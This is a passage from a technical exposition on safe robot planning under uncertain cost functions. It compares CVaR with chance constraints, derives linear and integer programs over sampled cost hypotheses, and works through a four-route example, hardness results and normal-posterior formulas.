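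VaR can fail to be subadditive even when losses are continuous. Tasche gives two independent, continuous losses, each with a VaR of 98 at level 0.99, whose sum has a VaR of about 203. For these losses, subadditivity fails at every level. Their tails are so heavy that their mean and CVaR are infinite, which cannot happen with a finite sample of cost hypotheses. For jointly normal costs, VaR is subadditive at every level above 0.5.

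CVaR is subadditive for all distributions with a finite mean, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short proof. Let τ and τ′ be the thresholds that attain the minimum for Z and Z′. The formula gives an upper bound at any threshold, including τ + τ′, and the positive part of a sum is at most the sum of the positive parts:

CVaR(Z + Z′) ≤ τ + τ′ + E[(Z + Z′ − τ − τ′)+] / (1 − β)
≤ τ + E[(Z − τ)+] / (1 − β) + τ′ + E[(Z′ − τ′)+] / (1 − β)
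= CVaR(Z) + CVaR(Z′)

The formula also gives the other three properties. Its value never falls when Z rises, and shifting Z or rescaling it by a positive factor shifts or rescales the best τ and the value in the same way.

### Mixing two policies

Subadditivity matters to a planner even when there is only one cost, because a planner can mix policies. Return to the posterior (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) over H1, H2 and H3, with β = 0.90. Route A has excess costs of (−1, −1, +20). Add a route E, through an area that is off limits only under H2, with excess costs of (−1, +20, −1). The robot can toss a fair coin before each run and take A on heads and E on tails. The occupancy measure of the mixture is the average of the two, and because excess cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so is its excess cost under each hypothesis:

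| Policy | H1 (0.88) | H2 (0.08) | H3 (0.04) | Violation probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −1 | −1 | +20 | 0.04 | 7.4 |
| Route E | −1 | +20 | −1 | 0.08 | 15.8 |
| Even mixture | −1 | +9.5 | +9.5 | 0.12 | 9.5 |

Both routes pass the chance constraint, but their mixture fails. The set of passing policies is therefore not convex, because a straight line between two members can leave it. A method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck in one part of such a set. Jiang and Xie (2020) note in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* that chance-constrained problems are NP-hard in general.

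The set of policies that pass a CVaR constraint is convex. If Z and Z′ both have a CVaR of at most 0, then for any λ between 0 and 1, subadditivity and then positive homogeneity give

CVaR(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≤ CVaR(λZ) + CVaR((1 − λ)Z′) = λ·CVaR(Z) + (1 − λ)·CVaR(Z′) ≤ 0

So every mixture of passing policies passes, and this is what makes a linear program possible.

The robot takes an acceptable route whichever way the coin lands, so one can object that the mixture's failure is an artifact. Whether it is depends on whether the excess cost is averaged over the coin flip. If it is, the mixture's average cost exceeds the limit under both H2 and H3. If the random variable is the cost of a single run, and each route costs the same on every run, the violation probability is the average of 0.04 and 0.08, or 0.06, and the mixture passes. CVaR also changes, from 9.5 to 11.6. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van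 Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, distinguish these two kinds of mixing for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Averaging two losses in every state gives a risk no higher than the average of their risks, while picking one of them at random gives a risk no lower than that average.

The chance constraint is sometimes convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result for a linear limit whose uncertain coefficients have a symmetric, log-concave joint density, such as a normal distribution. In that case, the set of decisions that satisfy the chance constraint is convex at any confidence level above 0.5. The probability can still be hard to compute, as in their example with independent coefficients that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Independent Beta(1, 1) distributions over the cost of each state–action pair would produce exactly this case.

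### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted posteriors

CVaR has a second formula, called the dual form, which *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states for costs. For a posterior over hypotheses it reads

CVaR_β(Z) = max over q of Σ_i q_i z_i, with 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i / (1 − β) and Σ_i q_i = 1

Here q is an alternative set of probabilities for the hypotheses. As *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains for rewards, the limit on q means that no outcome can become more than 1/(1 − β) times as probable as before. The mean is highest when q puts as much weight as the limit allows on the worst hypothesis, then on the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. This scales up the worst 1 − β share of the posterior to a total probability of 1, so the highest mean is the tail average.

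At β = 0.90, each hypothesis's probability can rise by at most a factor of ten. Route C has excess costs of (−2, −0.5, +0.5), so H3, which has the highest, rises first, from 0.04 to 0.40. The limit would let H2 rise from 0.08 to 0.80, but only 0.60 remains, so H2 rises to 0.60 and H1 falls to 0. The mean under (0, 0.60, 0.40) is 0.60 × (−0.5) + 0.40 × 0.5 = −0.1, which matches the CVaR found by averaging the tail.

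At β = 0 no probability can grow, so q equals p and CVaR is the posterior mean. As β rises, the limit loosens and CVaR never decreases. When 1 − β falls to the probability of the worst hypothesis, q can put all its weight on that hypothesis, and CVaR becomes the worst case. For this posterior, CVaR equals the worst case for every policy at β = 0.96, because the least probable hypothesis has probability 0.04.

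Passing a CVaR constraint therefore means passing the posterior-mean constraint under every posterior within the limit, which gives some protection against a badly chosen prior. In the earlier example where three people all walked around a room by the left, switching from the prior that penalized closed routes to equal priors raised the probability that both the middle and the right are off limits from 42% to 89%, a factor of about 2.1, and lowered the other three probabilities. A policy that passes CVaR at level 0.53 or above under the old posterior therefore satisfies the posterior-mean constraint under the new one. Switching back raises the probability that nothing is off limits about 47-fold, so the same guarantee requires a level of about 0.98. No level protects against a hypothesis with zero posterior probability, because zero times any factor is still zero.

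Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that generalizes this to all coherent measures. Each one equals the largest mean over some set of alternative distributions, and coherent measures differ only in that set.

### The class in which CVaR is the tightest approximation

Nemirovski and Shapiro call a substitute for the chance constraint conservative if every policy that passes it also satisfies the chance constraint, and convex if the passing policies form a convex set. Their result that CVaR is the mildest such substitute in one class, mentioned earlier, covers the conditions that one can build from a single function ψ:

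there is a t > 0 such that E[ψ(Z/t)] ≤ 1 − β

Here ψ is nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for z > 0.

A convex function lies on or above its tangents. If ψ has slope a at 0, then ψ(z) is at least 1 + az, and because ψ is also nonnegative, it is at least max(1 + az, 0). (If a is 0, ψ never falls below 1 and no policy can satisfy its condition.) Rescaling t removes the factor a, so every policy that satisfies the condition for any other ψ also satisfies the condition for the ramp max(1 + z, 0). The ramp's condition is that CVaR is at most 0. This does not show that CVaR is the least restrictive of all convex conditions, or the best way to find a policy that satisfies the chance constraint.

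The exponential function ψ(z) = e^z belongs to the same class and shows what tightness is worth. Its condition says that the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is at most 0, where

EVaR_β(Z) = min over t > 0 of t · ln( E[e^{Z/t}] / (1 − β) )

EVaR is also coherent, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) notes. At level 0.90, route C has an EVaR of about 0.21, so the exponential condition rejects a route that CVaR accepts. EVaR is easier to compute than CVaR when the cost is a sum of many independent terms, because E[e^{Z/t}] is then a product of simple factors, while Nemirovski and Shapiro know of no efficient way to compute the ramp's average, even for simple distributions.

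Jiang and Xie show that a method outside the class can achieve a higher reward under the same chance constraint. Their method, ALSO-X, sets a target for the reward, finds the policy with the smallest average overspend E[(Z)+] among those that reach the target, and checks whether this policy meets the chance constraint. It then raises or lowers the target by bisection. They prove that the result is never worse than the CVaR solution if the set of decisions is convex and the uncertain limits are convex in the decision. Planning over occupancy measures meets both conditions, but choosing between a few fixed routes does not. They give an example with one yes-or-no decision in which CVaR finds the optimum and ALSO-X finds no acceptable solution. In their tests on linear problems, ALSO-X usually took longer than CVaR because it solves many similar problems in turn. The guarantee concerns only reward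 under the chance constraint, so it is no reason to drop CVaR for anyone who chose it to limit the size of violations.

### Whether coherence is the right standard

CVaR is not the only coherent risk measure. The posterior mean and the worst case are also coherent, but in the four-route example, using the posterior mean sent the robot through the dangerous shortcut and using the worst case kept it at the door. Coherence does not determine the level β either.

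Tasche reports a result that comes closer to singling out CVaR. Among measures that are coherent and depend only on the distribution of the loss, CVaR is the smallest that is never below VaR. Of these measures, it is therefore the least conservative that still guarantees the chance constraint. If the measure may depend on more than the distribution, no smallest one exists.

Other work derives CVaR directly from axioms. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, describe an earlier derivation from four axioms. They call one of these axioms, which denies any reward for concentrated risks, "arguably quite strong" and replace it with a weaker one. Blier-Wong and colleagues consider two institutions that toss a coin to decide which of two losses each must bear. They require that a side payment, which depends only on the coin, can remove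 the extra risk that the toss creates. CVaR meets this requirement and VaR does not. The requirement is reasonable for bank regulation, but it is less clear why a robot's constraint should satisfy it, since the robot does not trade losses with anyone.

Relaxing or changing the axioms gives other measures. Spectral measures average CVaR over several levels, and remain coherent. Brown and colleagues' blend of the posterior mean with CVaR is one of them. The entropic risk measure is

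(1/γ) · ln E[e^{γZ}]

where a larger γ means more caution. It is monotone and translation invariant, and the policies that pass it form a convex set, but it is neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. The measures give different verdicts on the four routes (rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0):

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | C |
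| Half posterior mean, half CVaR at 0.90 | 3.6 | −0.16 | −0.94 | −1 | B |
| EVaR at 0.90 | 16.8 | 0.5 | 0.21 | −1 | D |
| Entropic, γ = 1 | 16.8 | −0.65 | −1.45 | −1 | B |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.82 | −1.78 | −1 | A |

Route B violates the constraint with probability 0.12, so neither the half-and-half measure nor the entropic measure at γ = 1 guarantees the chance constraint at 0.90.

The two entropic rows also show why positive homogeneity matters for learned constraints. Keeping γ at 0.01 and expressing all costs and budgets in units a hundred times smaller has the same effect as setting γ to 1, and route A goes from passing to failing. This is harmless if a designer knows the unit and sets γ to match. But an inferred cost function often has no natural unit, and a measure is then hard to use if whether a route passes depends on the unit. Majumdar and Pavone's argument for homogeneity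 likewise assumes that costs are in money.

Critics reply that scale can matter when costs are measured in a real unit. Doubling a large financial position may more than double its risk, because a large position is hard to sell, so Föllmer and Schied relaxed the axioms in 2002 to require only convexity. The same could hold for harm, if a community recovers from ten injuries much more easily than from a thousand. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that only the plain mean satisfies both positive homogeneity and the rule that mixing two losses with a common third loss, by a fair coin, leaves their ranking unchanged. With a continuity condition, homogeneity leads to CVaR, while the mixing rule leads to the entropic measure.

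CVaR breaks the mixing rule because it depends only on the tail. At level 0.90, a certain loss of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and a 5% chance of losing 10 has a CVaR of 5. If a fair coin is flipped and heads replaces either one with a loss of 20, both have a CVaR of 20, so minimizing CVaR gives no reason to prefer one to the other. CVaR likewise fails to distinguish between a robot's policies if half of its posterior lies on a hypothesis under which every policy is equally bad.

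Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, criticizes subadditivity, arguing that bank mergers can create extra risk. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the axiom has a clear meaning in low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot might incur one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but be unable to perform one task without the other. Majumdar and Pavone also accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions.

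Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR constraint can make a robot reject a plan that it will accept whatever it learns next. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.475 and 0.025, a policy has excess costs of 0, −1 and +1 under them, and β is 0.90. The CVaR is 0.025 × 1 / 0.10 = 0.25, so the policy fails. Now suppose the robot is about to learn whether the first hypothesis is true. If it is, the excess cost is 0 and the policy passes. If not, the other two have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the worst 10% is half +1 and half −1, the CVaR is 0, and the policy passes again. A chance constraint cannot produce this reversal, because the current violation probability is the average of the violation probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by the probability of that observation.

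Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example for a CVaR on final cost and call the failure time inconsistency. They fix it by working backwards from the end and, at each step, applying a one-step risk measure to the next step's cost plus the risk of what follows it. This restores consistency, but they concede that the nested risk value is harder to interpret than the CVaR of total cost.

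## Linear programs over sampled cost functions

The policies that satisfy a CVaR constraint form a convex set, and the excess cost under each hypothesis is linear in the occupancy measure. A planner with a sampled posterior can therefore find the best such policy by linear programming, that is, by maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems quickly even with many thousands of variables. A chance constraint on the same samples gives an integer program, which can take far longer to solve.

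### One known cost function

The planner solves for an occupancy measure and works out the policy afterwards. Let u(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, now as an unknown. Let p_0(s) be the probability of starting in s, and let r·u stand for the sum of r(s, a)u(s, a) over all pairs. With a single known cost function, the program is

maximize r·u

subject to Σ_a u(s′, a) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a) for every state s′

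c·u ≤ d

u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The equalities, called flow constraints, balance the visits to each state. The left side counts the actions taken there, one per visit, and the right side counts the arrivals, which are either starts in that state or moves into it from the previous step. The constraints ensure that every solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, as *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) notes. Without them, the solver could place unlimited visits on the action with the highest reward. Summed over all states, they fix the total number of visits at 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95.

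The program has one variable per state–action pair and one equality per state, so a grid of 3,600 cells with four actions gives 14,400 variables and 3,600 equalities. Each additional known rule adds only one row, as in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), which starts from the same program with several cost functions, each with its own upper bound.

### N sampled hypotheses

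Now suppose that the planner has N cost hypotheses with weights p_i and wants a CVaR of at most ω, where ω is usually 0. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula contains the positive part (z_i − τ)+, which is not linear. The standard remedy is to give each hypothesis an extra variable y_i, called a slack, that stands in for it:

maximize r·u

subject to the flow constraints and u ≥ 0

c_i·u − d_i − τ ≤ y_i for i = 1, …, N

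y_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

τ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − β) ≤ ω

The objective and the flow constraints are the same as before. The next two lines force y_i to be at least the amount by which the excess cost under hypothesis i is above the threshold τ, and at least 0. The last line is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with y_i in place of the positive part.

The solver may choose y_i larger than the positive part. But a larger y_i only makes the last line harder to satisfy, so a policy that satisfies it with larger y_i also satisfies it with each y_i equal to the positive part. The solver also chooses τ. The expression is never below the CVaR and equals it at the best τ, so some choice of τ and y satisfies the program exactly when the policy's CVaR is at most ω.

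The CVaR constraint adds N + 1 variables (the slacks and τ) and N + 1 constraints, plus the sign conditions on the slacks. On the grid above, 2,000 samples would add 2,001 of each. Writing the condition out directly would take far more constraints. With 1,000 equally weighted samples and β = 0.95, a CVaR of at most 0 means that the excess costs of every set of 50 samples sum to at most 0, which is about 10^85 constraints.

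The new rows have more nonzero entries than the flow constraints, because a sampled cost function can put a cost on every state–action pair. If each cost function is a weighted sum of k features, such as closeness to people or speed, the planner can add one variable per feature for its total under the policy. Each new row then has only k + 2 nonzero entries.

If the constraint in the last line is not tight, the solver may return any τ and slacks that satisfy it, so the returned τ need not be the VaR. Computing the excess costs from u and sorting them is a safer way to report a policy's risk.

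### From the occupancy measure to a policy

The policy takes each action in proportion to its visits:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_{a′} u(s, a′)

If the total for a state is 0, the robot never reaches that state and the choice there does not matter. To see that this policy really has occupancy measure u, write ν(s) for the total in state s and substitute u(s, a) = ν(s)π(a | s) into the flow constraints:

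ν(s′) = p_0(s′) + γ Σ_s ν(s) Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

These equations describe the discounted visits that π produces. They have a single solution when γ < 1, so ν is that solution. Normalizing a u that violates the flow constraints also gives a policy, but its occupancy measure differs from u and its CVaR may differ too. The planner should therefore re-evaluate the policy after an approximate solve.

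The optimal policy may be random in some states, but it needs no memory of earlier steps. Any policy with memory has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, so some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost under every hypothesis. This holds as long as the robot learns nothing about the cost function while acting. The program fixes the posterior at the start, so it cannot represent a plan to gather information about the cost function before choosing what to do.

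### BROIL, and the changes for costs

Brown and colleagues built this program for uncertain reward functions and called their method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). With R_i for the i-th sampled reward function, σ for the threshold and λ for the weight on the mean, it solves

maximize λ Σ_i p_i R_i·u + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ_i p_i (σ − R_i·u)+ / (1 − β) ]

subject to the flow constraints. Adapting it to costs takes a few changes. High costs are bad, so the positive part becomes (z_i − τ)+ and the formula minimizes over the threshold. The reward is now known and has a separate place in the objective, while the CVaR moves into a constraint. This means that the program can have no solution, which never happens to BROIL, since some policy always has the best CVaR. If no policy passes, the planner can minimize the CVaR to find the smallest ω that would work, and a person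 can decide whether that is acceptable.

Costs also come with budgets, which BROIL's basic version lacks. Brown and colleagues' second version scores a policy by its return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. This subtracts a constant for each sample, as the budget d_i does. A designer who has cost functions but no budgets could similarly set d_i to the demonstrator's cost under hypothesis i, estimated from the recorded trajectories. The constraint then requires the policy to cost no more than the demonstrator, on average over the tail.

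The standard-form program in BROIL's appendix has a sign error. It adds the slack term to the objective being maximized instead of subtracting it, so a solver could raise the objective without limit by increasing the slacks.

Brown and colleagues report that the program took an average of 119 seconds for a 60-by-60 grid, using SciPy's standard solver on a laptop. They also ran instances with thousands of states and thousands of reward functions. They compare the 119 seconds with two hours for a CVaR method on a similar grid with a known reward function. That method solves a harder problem, because it controls the outcome of individual runs, which the occupancy measure does not determine. The 119 seconds also exclude the time to draw the samples, which usually requires solving a planning problem repeatedly. For constraints inferred in the same way, the linear program probably takes less time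 than the sampling.

### Variants of the program

If the designer wants the safest policy that still earns at least R, the same variables serve with the roles exchanged:

minimize τ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − β)

subject to r·u ≥ R, the flow constraints and the slack constraints

A weighted mix of the posterior mean and CVaR adds no variables at all, because the mean excess cost is c̄·u − d̄, where c̄ and d̄ are the averages of the sampled cost functions and budgets. The planner replaces the CVaR expression, in the objective or in the constraint, with

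λ (c̄·u − d̄) + (1 − λ) [ τ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − β) ]

A designer who has no particular β in mind can fix the reward and ask for the highest level at which some policy passes. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, describe a quantity that answers this, the buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE). It is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a given threshold. For a threshold of 0,

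bPOE(Z) = min over a ≥ 0 of E[(aZ + 1)+]

and a policy has a CVaR of at most 0 at level β when its bPOE is at most 1 − β. For route C in the four-route example, the minimum is 0.08, at a = 2, so C passes at every level up to 0.92. The product of a and u looks nonlinear, but the planner can solve for v = a·u directly. The starting probabilities, the budgets and the reward floor are then multiplied by a, and every line stays linear.

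With K rules, the planner can constrain each rule separately or constrain the largest excess cost. Separate constraints need a threshold and N slacks for each rule, which adds K(N + 1) variables and as many constraints. Constraining the largest excess needs one threshold and one slack y_i per sample, shared by all K rules, which adds N + 1 variables and KN + 1 constraints.

The two treatments can disagree. Take hypotheses with probabilities 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08, and a policy with these excess costs:

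| Rule | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 | CVaR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −4 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Speed | −4 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | −4 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The policy satisfies each rule's constraint separately, but it breaks one of the rules with probability 0.16. Constraining the maximum detects this. It also requires the designer to put collisions and speeding on a common scale, because the maximum compares them. Separate constraints with ω = 0 do not depend on the scale of either rule.

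### The chance constraint as an integer program

Under a chance constraint, the planner also has to choose which hypotheses to waive, up to a total probability of 1 − β. The usual formulation gives each hypothesis a variable b_i that is 1 if the planner waives it and 0 otherwise:

c_i·u − d_i ≤ M_i b_i for i = 1, …, N

Σ_i p_i b_i ≤ 1 − β

b_i is 0 or 1

together with the objective and flow constraints from before. If b_i is 0, the policy must stay within budget under hypothesis i. If b_i is 1, the limit rises to M_i, a number so large that the line no longer matters. A safe value for M_i is the highest excess cost that any policy could have under hypothesis i, which the planner can find by solving one ordinary planning problem that maximizes cost.

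Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, review this formulation and ways to solve it faster. It adds N variables and N + 1 constraints to the basic program, so it is about the same size as the CVaR program, but the zero-or-one condition makes it harder to solve. Solvers first relax this condition by letting each b_i take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound on the reward. They then fix some of the b_i and repeat. The bound is weak when M_i is large. If a policy overspends by 20 under a hypothesis with probability 0.04, and M_i is 1,000, the relaxed program needs a b_i of only 0.02, which uses 0.0008 of the allowance instead of 0.04. *Presolve techniques for quasi-convex chance constraints with finite-support low-dimensional uncertainty* (2025) describes the same weakness and uses heuristics to compute tighter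 bounds before the search starts.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang also describe "quantile cuts", which bound the reward using the limit on how many hypotheses the planner may waive. Suppose the hypotheses have equal weights and the planner may waive k of them. For each hypothesis, the planner finds the highest reward a policy could earn if only that hypothesis had to hold. Among the k + 1 lowest of these rewards, at least one comes from a hypothesis that the planner does not waive, so the final reward cannot exceed the (k + 1)-th lowest. This bound requires solving N ordinary planning problems and can remove a large part of the search.

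Such cuts can make a large difference. Küçükyavuz and Jiang summarize tests on assigning servers to clients under 2,000 or 2,500 demand scenarios. The plain formulation reached the one-hour limit on all 36 instances, while a method with stronger cuts solved all but two. Those problems include extra decisions for every scenario, so a planning problem with the same number of samples should be easier. Still, an exact chance constraint is demanding to solve with thousands of samples, a number that is ordinary for CVaR.

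### The four routes with randomized choice

The four-route example is small enough to solve by hand. The robot makes one choice, so the occupancy measure is the probability of taking each route, and the flow constraints require these probabilities to add up to 1. Routes A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0. Their excess costs under H1, H2 and H3 are (−1, −1, +20) for A, (−1, +0.5, +0.5) for B, (−2, −0.5, +0.5) for C and (−1, −1, −1) for D.

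At β = 0.90, the optimal choice under the chance constraint is still A, with a reward of 10. A has the highest reward and satisfies the constraint by itself, so mixing cannot improve on it.

With a CVaR of at most 0, the best policy takes B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6, for a reward of 44/6, about 7.33. Its excess costs are −11/6 under H1, −1/3 under H2 and +1/2 under H3. The solver sets τ = −1/3, which makes the slacks 0, 0 and 5/6, and the last line of the program reads

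−1/3 + 0.04 × (5/6) / 0.10 = −1/3 + 1/3 = 0

Without randomization, the robot would choose C, which has a value of 7. C's CVaR of −0.1 leaves some slack in the constraint, and mixing in some of B uses it up.

The worst-case constraint requires c_i·u ≤ d_i under every hypothesis, which takes N rows and no new variables. The best policy takes B with probability 2/3 and waits at the door (D) with probability 1/3, for a reward of 6. Under both H2 and H3 its excess cost is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0. If the robot had to choose a single route, it could only wait at the door for a reward of 0, so randomization helps most here.

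The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Level β | Chance constraint | Reward | CVaR ≤ 0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 10 | A 48%, B 52% | 9.48 |
| 0.80 | A | 10 | A 3%, B 97% | 9.03 |
| 0.90 | A | 10 | B 17%, C 83% | 7.33 |
| 0.93 | A | 10 | C 93%, D 7% | 6.53 |
| 0.95 | A | 10 | B 67%, D 33% | 6 |
| 0.97 | B 67%, D 33% | 6 | B 67%, D 33% | 6 |

Under the CVaR constraint, the reward falls gradually as β rises. Under the chance constraint, it stays at 10 until β passes 0.96, the probability that A is within budget, and then drops to 6 at once.

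These mixtures average the cost over the robot's random choice, as in the earlier coin toss between two routes. Under H2, the policy for β = 0.90 stays within budget on average, but one run in six takes route B and exceeds the budget by 0.5. A designer who objects to this can require a deterministic policy, but that needs a zero-or-one variable for each state–action pair, so even the CVaR problem becomes an integer program.

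With three hypotheses, the planner can also solve the chance-constrained problem without integer variables, by solving one linear program for each set of hypotheses that it may waive. At β = 0.90 it may waive H2 or H3 but not both, since together they have probability 0.12. Waiving H3 gives route A and a reward of 10. Waiving H2 gives the same mixture of B and D as the worst-case constraint, with a reward of 6. Go and colleagues avoid the search by choosing the retained samples once, before they optimize the decision. The result always satisfies the chance constraint on the samples, but a poor choice can lose reward, as in this example, where waiving H2 instead of H3 lowers the reward from 10 to 6.

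Trying every set of samples to waive becomes impractical as the number of samples grows. With 20 equally weighted samples at β = 0.90, the planner may waive two, which leaves 190 pairs to try. With 100 samples it may waive ten, which leaves about 17 trillion sets.

### Delage and Mannor's hardness result

A large number of sets does not prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid trying them all. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied how far one can get with a percentile criterion. The planner looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return y:

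maximize y over policies and y, subject to Pr(R·u ≥ y) ≥ β

The probability is over the planner's uncertainty about the model, and R·u is the expected return over runs, so this is the VaR of the expected return across hypotheses.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that they proved the problem NP-hard for general uncertainty about the model's parameters, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. It remains NP-hard when the transition probabilities are known and only the reward function is uncertain, if any distribution over reward functions is allowed. When that distribution is normal, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently.

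The planner's problem here differs from Delage and Mannor's because the reward is known and the constraint is uncertain, but it is just as hard. Suppose a fast method could decide whether some policy satisfies a chance constraint with uncertain costs. Let the costs be K − R_i(s, a), with K large enough to keep them all positive, and let the budget be K/(1 − γ) − y. Discounted visits total 1/(1 − γ), so a policy stays within this budget under hypothesis i exactly when its return under R_i is at least y. The method could then test any y, and a search over y would solve Delage and Mannor's problem.

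The hardness result concerns the worst instances of a general class, so it does not rule out fast solutions for a handful of hypotheses or for a particular posterior. It does not apply to CVaR, because the CVaR program is linear and can be solved in polynomial time. Brown and colleagues cite the hardness of optimizing VaR as one reason for using CVaR in BROIL.

The survey also reports a condition, due to Chen and Bowling, that explains why CVaR is tractable. The condition applies to a ranking of the hypotheses from worst return to best, with a weight on each position. If the weights are piecewise smooth and never increase toward the better end, a planner can approximate the best policy in polynomial time when the rewards are uncertain. CVaR meets this condition because it gives equal weight to the worst 1 − β share and none to the rest. The percentile criterion puts all its weight on a single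 position and none on anything worse, so its weights increase at that position and violate the condition.

CVaR loses this advantage if the transition probabilities are uncertain too. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each hypothesis, and the requirement that they all come from the same policy is not linear. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that finding one policy for several transition models is NP-hard even if the objective is only the average return, so the difficulty comes from needing a single policy, whichever risk measure the planner uses. Chen and Bowling's guarantee for uncertain transitions holds only when the number of steps is fixed. The linear programs in this section are therefore for a robot that knows how its actions move it but is unsure what they cost.

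### Normal posteriors

If the posterior over costs and budgets is jointly normal, the planner needs no samples. As noted earlier, the excess cost of a policy is then normal too, with mean m(u) = c̄·u − d̄ and a standard deviation s(u). With known budgets,

s(u) = √(uᵀ Σ u)

where Σ holds the covariances between the costs of the state–action pairs. Both criteria take the same form,

m(u) + k·s(u) ≤ 0

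so the expected cost plus k standard deviations must be at most the budget. For the chance constraint, k is the β-quantile of the standard normal distribution, q. For CVaR, one can use the fact, which Norton and colleagues state, that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles above level β. Averaging the standard normal quantiles gives

k = (1 / (1 − β)) ∫ x φ(x) dx, from q to infinity, = φ(q) / (1 − β)

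where φ is the standard normal density. At β = 0.95, q is 1.645 and φ(q) is 0.103, so k is 2.063.

| Level β | k for the chance constraint | k for CVaR | Chance-constraint level with the same k as CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.282 | 1.755 | 0.960 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 2.063 | 0.980 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 2.665 | 0.996 |

A CVaR constraint at level 0.95 accepts the same policies as a chance constraint at about 0.98. When k ≥ 0, which for the chance constraint means β ≥ 0.5, the condition is a second-order cone constraint. This form needs no per-sample variables, and it makes the chance constraint as easy to solve as the CVaR constraint.

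Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, give the version for rewards, in which the planner maximizes the mean return minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They add that the formula fails for distributions in general, but *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) gives the same kind of program for elliptically symmetric distributions, a family that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed Student's t. Within such a family, every policy's excess cost has the same shape and differs only in its mean and spread, so although the values of k change, one chance-constraint level still matches the CVaR level for every policy. Ruan and colleagues also show that planning against all distributions within a set distance of such a posterior is equivalent to using the percentile criterion at a stricter level, so a designer who only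 partly trusts the normal model can raise k.

The covariances matter as much as the variances. In the earlier strip of ten cells, each cell has a 10% chance of costing 1, so its cost has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the cells are independent, the cost of crossing has a standard deviation of about 0.95, and the mean plus 2.063 standard deviations is about 3.0. If the cells are either all off limits or all allowed, the standard deviation is 3 and that sum is about 7.2. Each cell's variance is the same in both cases, so a model that records only those variances gives the same result for both.

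A normal posterior is a reasonable model when a method estimates a smooth cost from many noisy ratings, and it is exact when a Gaussian process models the cost itself. It fits badly when the question is whether an area is forbidden, and it can then make a route look either safer or riskier than it is. Suppose the whole strip is off limits with probability 10% and the budget is 8. At β = 0.95, the normal formulas give the cost of crossing a VaR of 5.9 and a CVaR of 7.2, both within budget. But crossing has a 10% chance of costing 10, so the true VaR and CVaR are both 10. Route A shows the opposite error. Its excess cost has a mean of −0.16 and a standard deviation of about 4.1, so at β = 0.90 the normal formula gives a VaR of 5.1 and rejects the route, although it stays within budget with probability 0.96.

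## Sampling methods and the error in an estimated tail

A linear program needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, and a robot moving among people rarely has a formula for how they move. In these cases the planner can run a policy in a simulator or in the real world, use those runs and a sample of cost hypotheses to estimate the CVaR of the excess cost, and improve the policy in small steps. Sampling the runs and sampling the hypotheses both add error, and the error is largest in the tail, which is the only part of the distribution that CVaR averages.

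### The gradient of CVaR

Let the policy have adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The dual form writes CVaR as the largest mean over the allowed reweightings q of the posterior:

CVaR_β(Z) = max over q of Σ_i q_i z_i(θ)

Let q* be the best reweighting for the current policy. A small change in θ changes every z_i a little and may also change the best q. But q* already gives the maximum, so small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the value. Only the changes in z_i matter, and the budgets drop out because they are constants:

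∇CVaR_β(Z) = Σ_i q_i* ∇J_{c_i}(π_θ)

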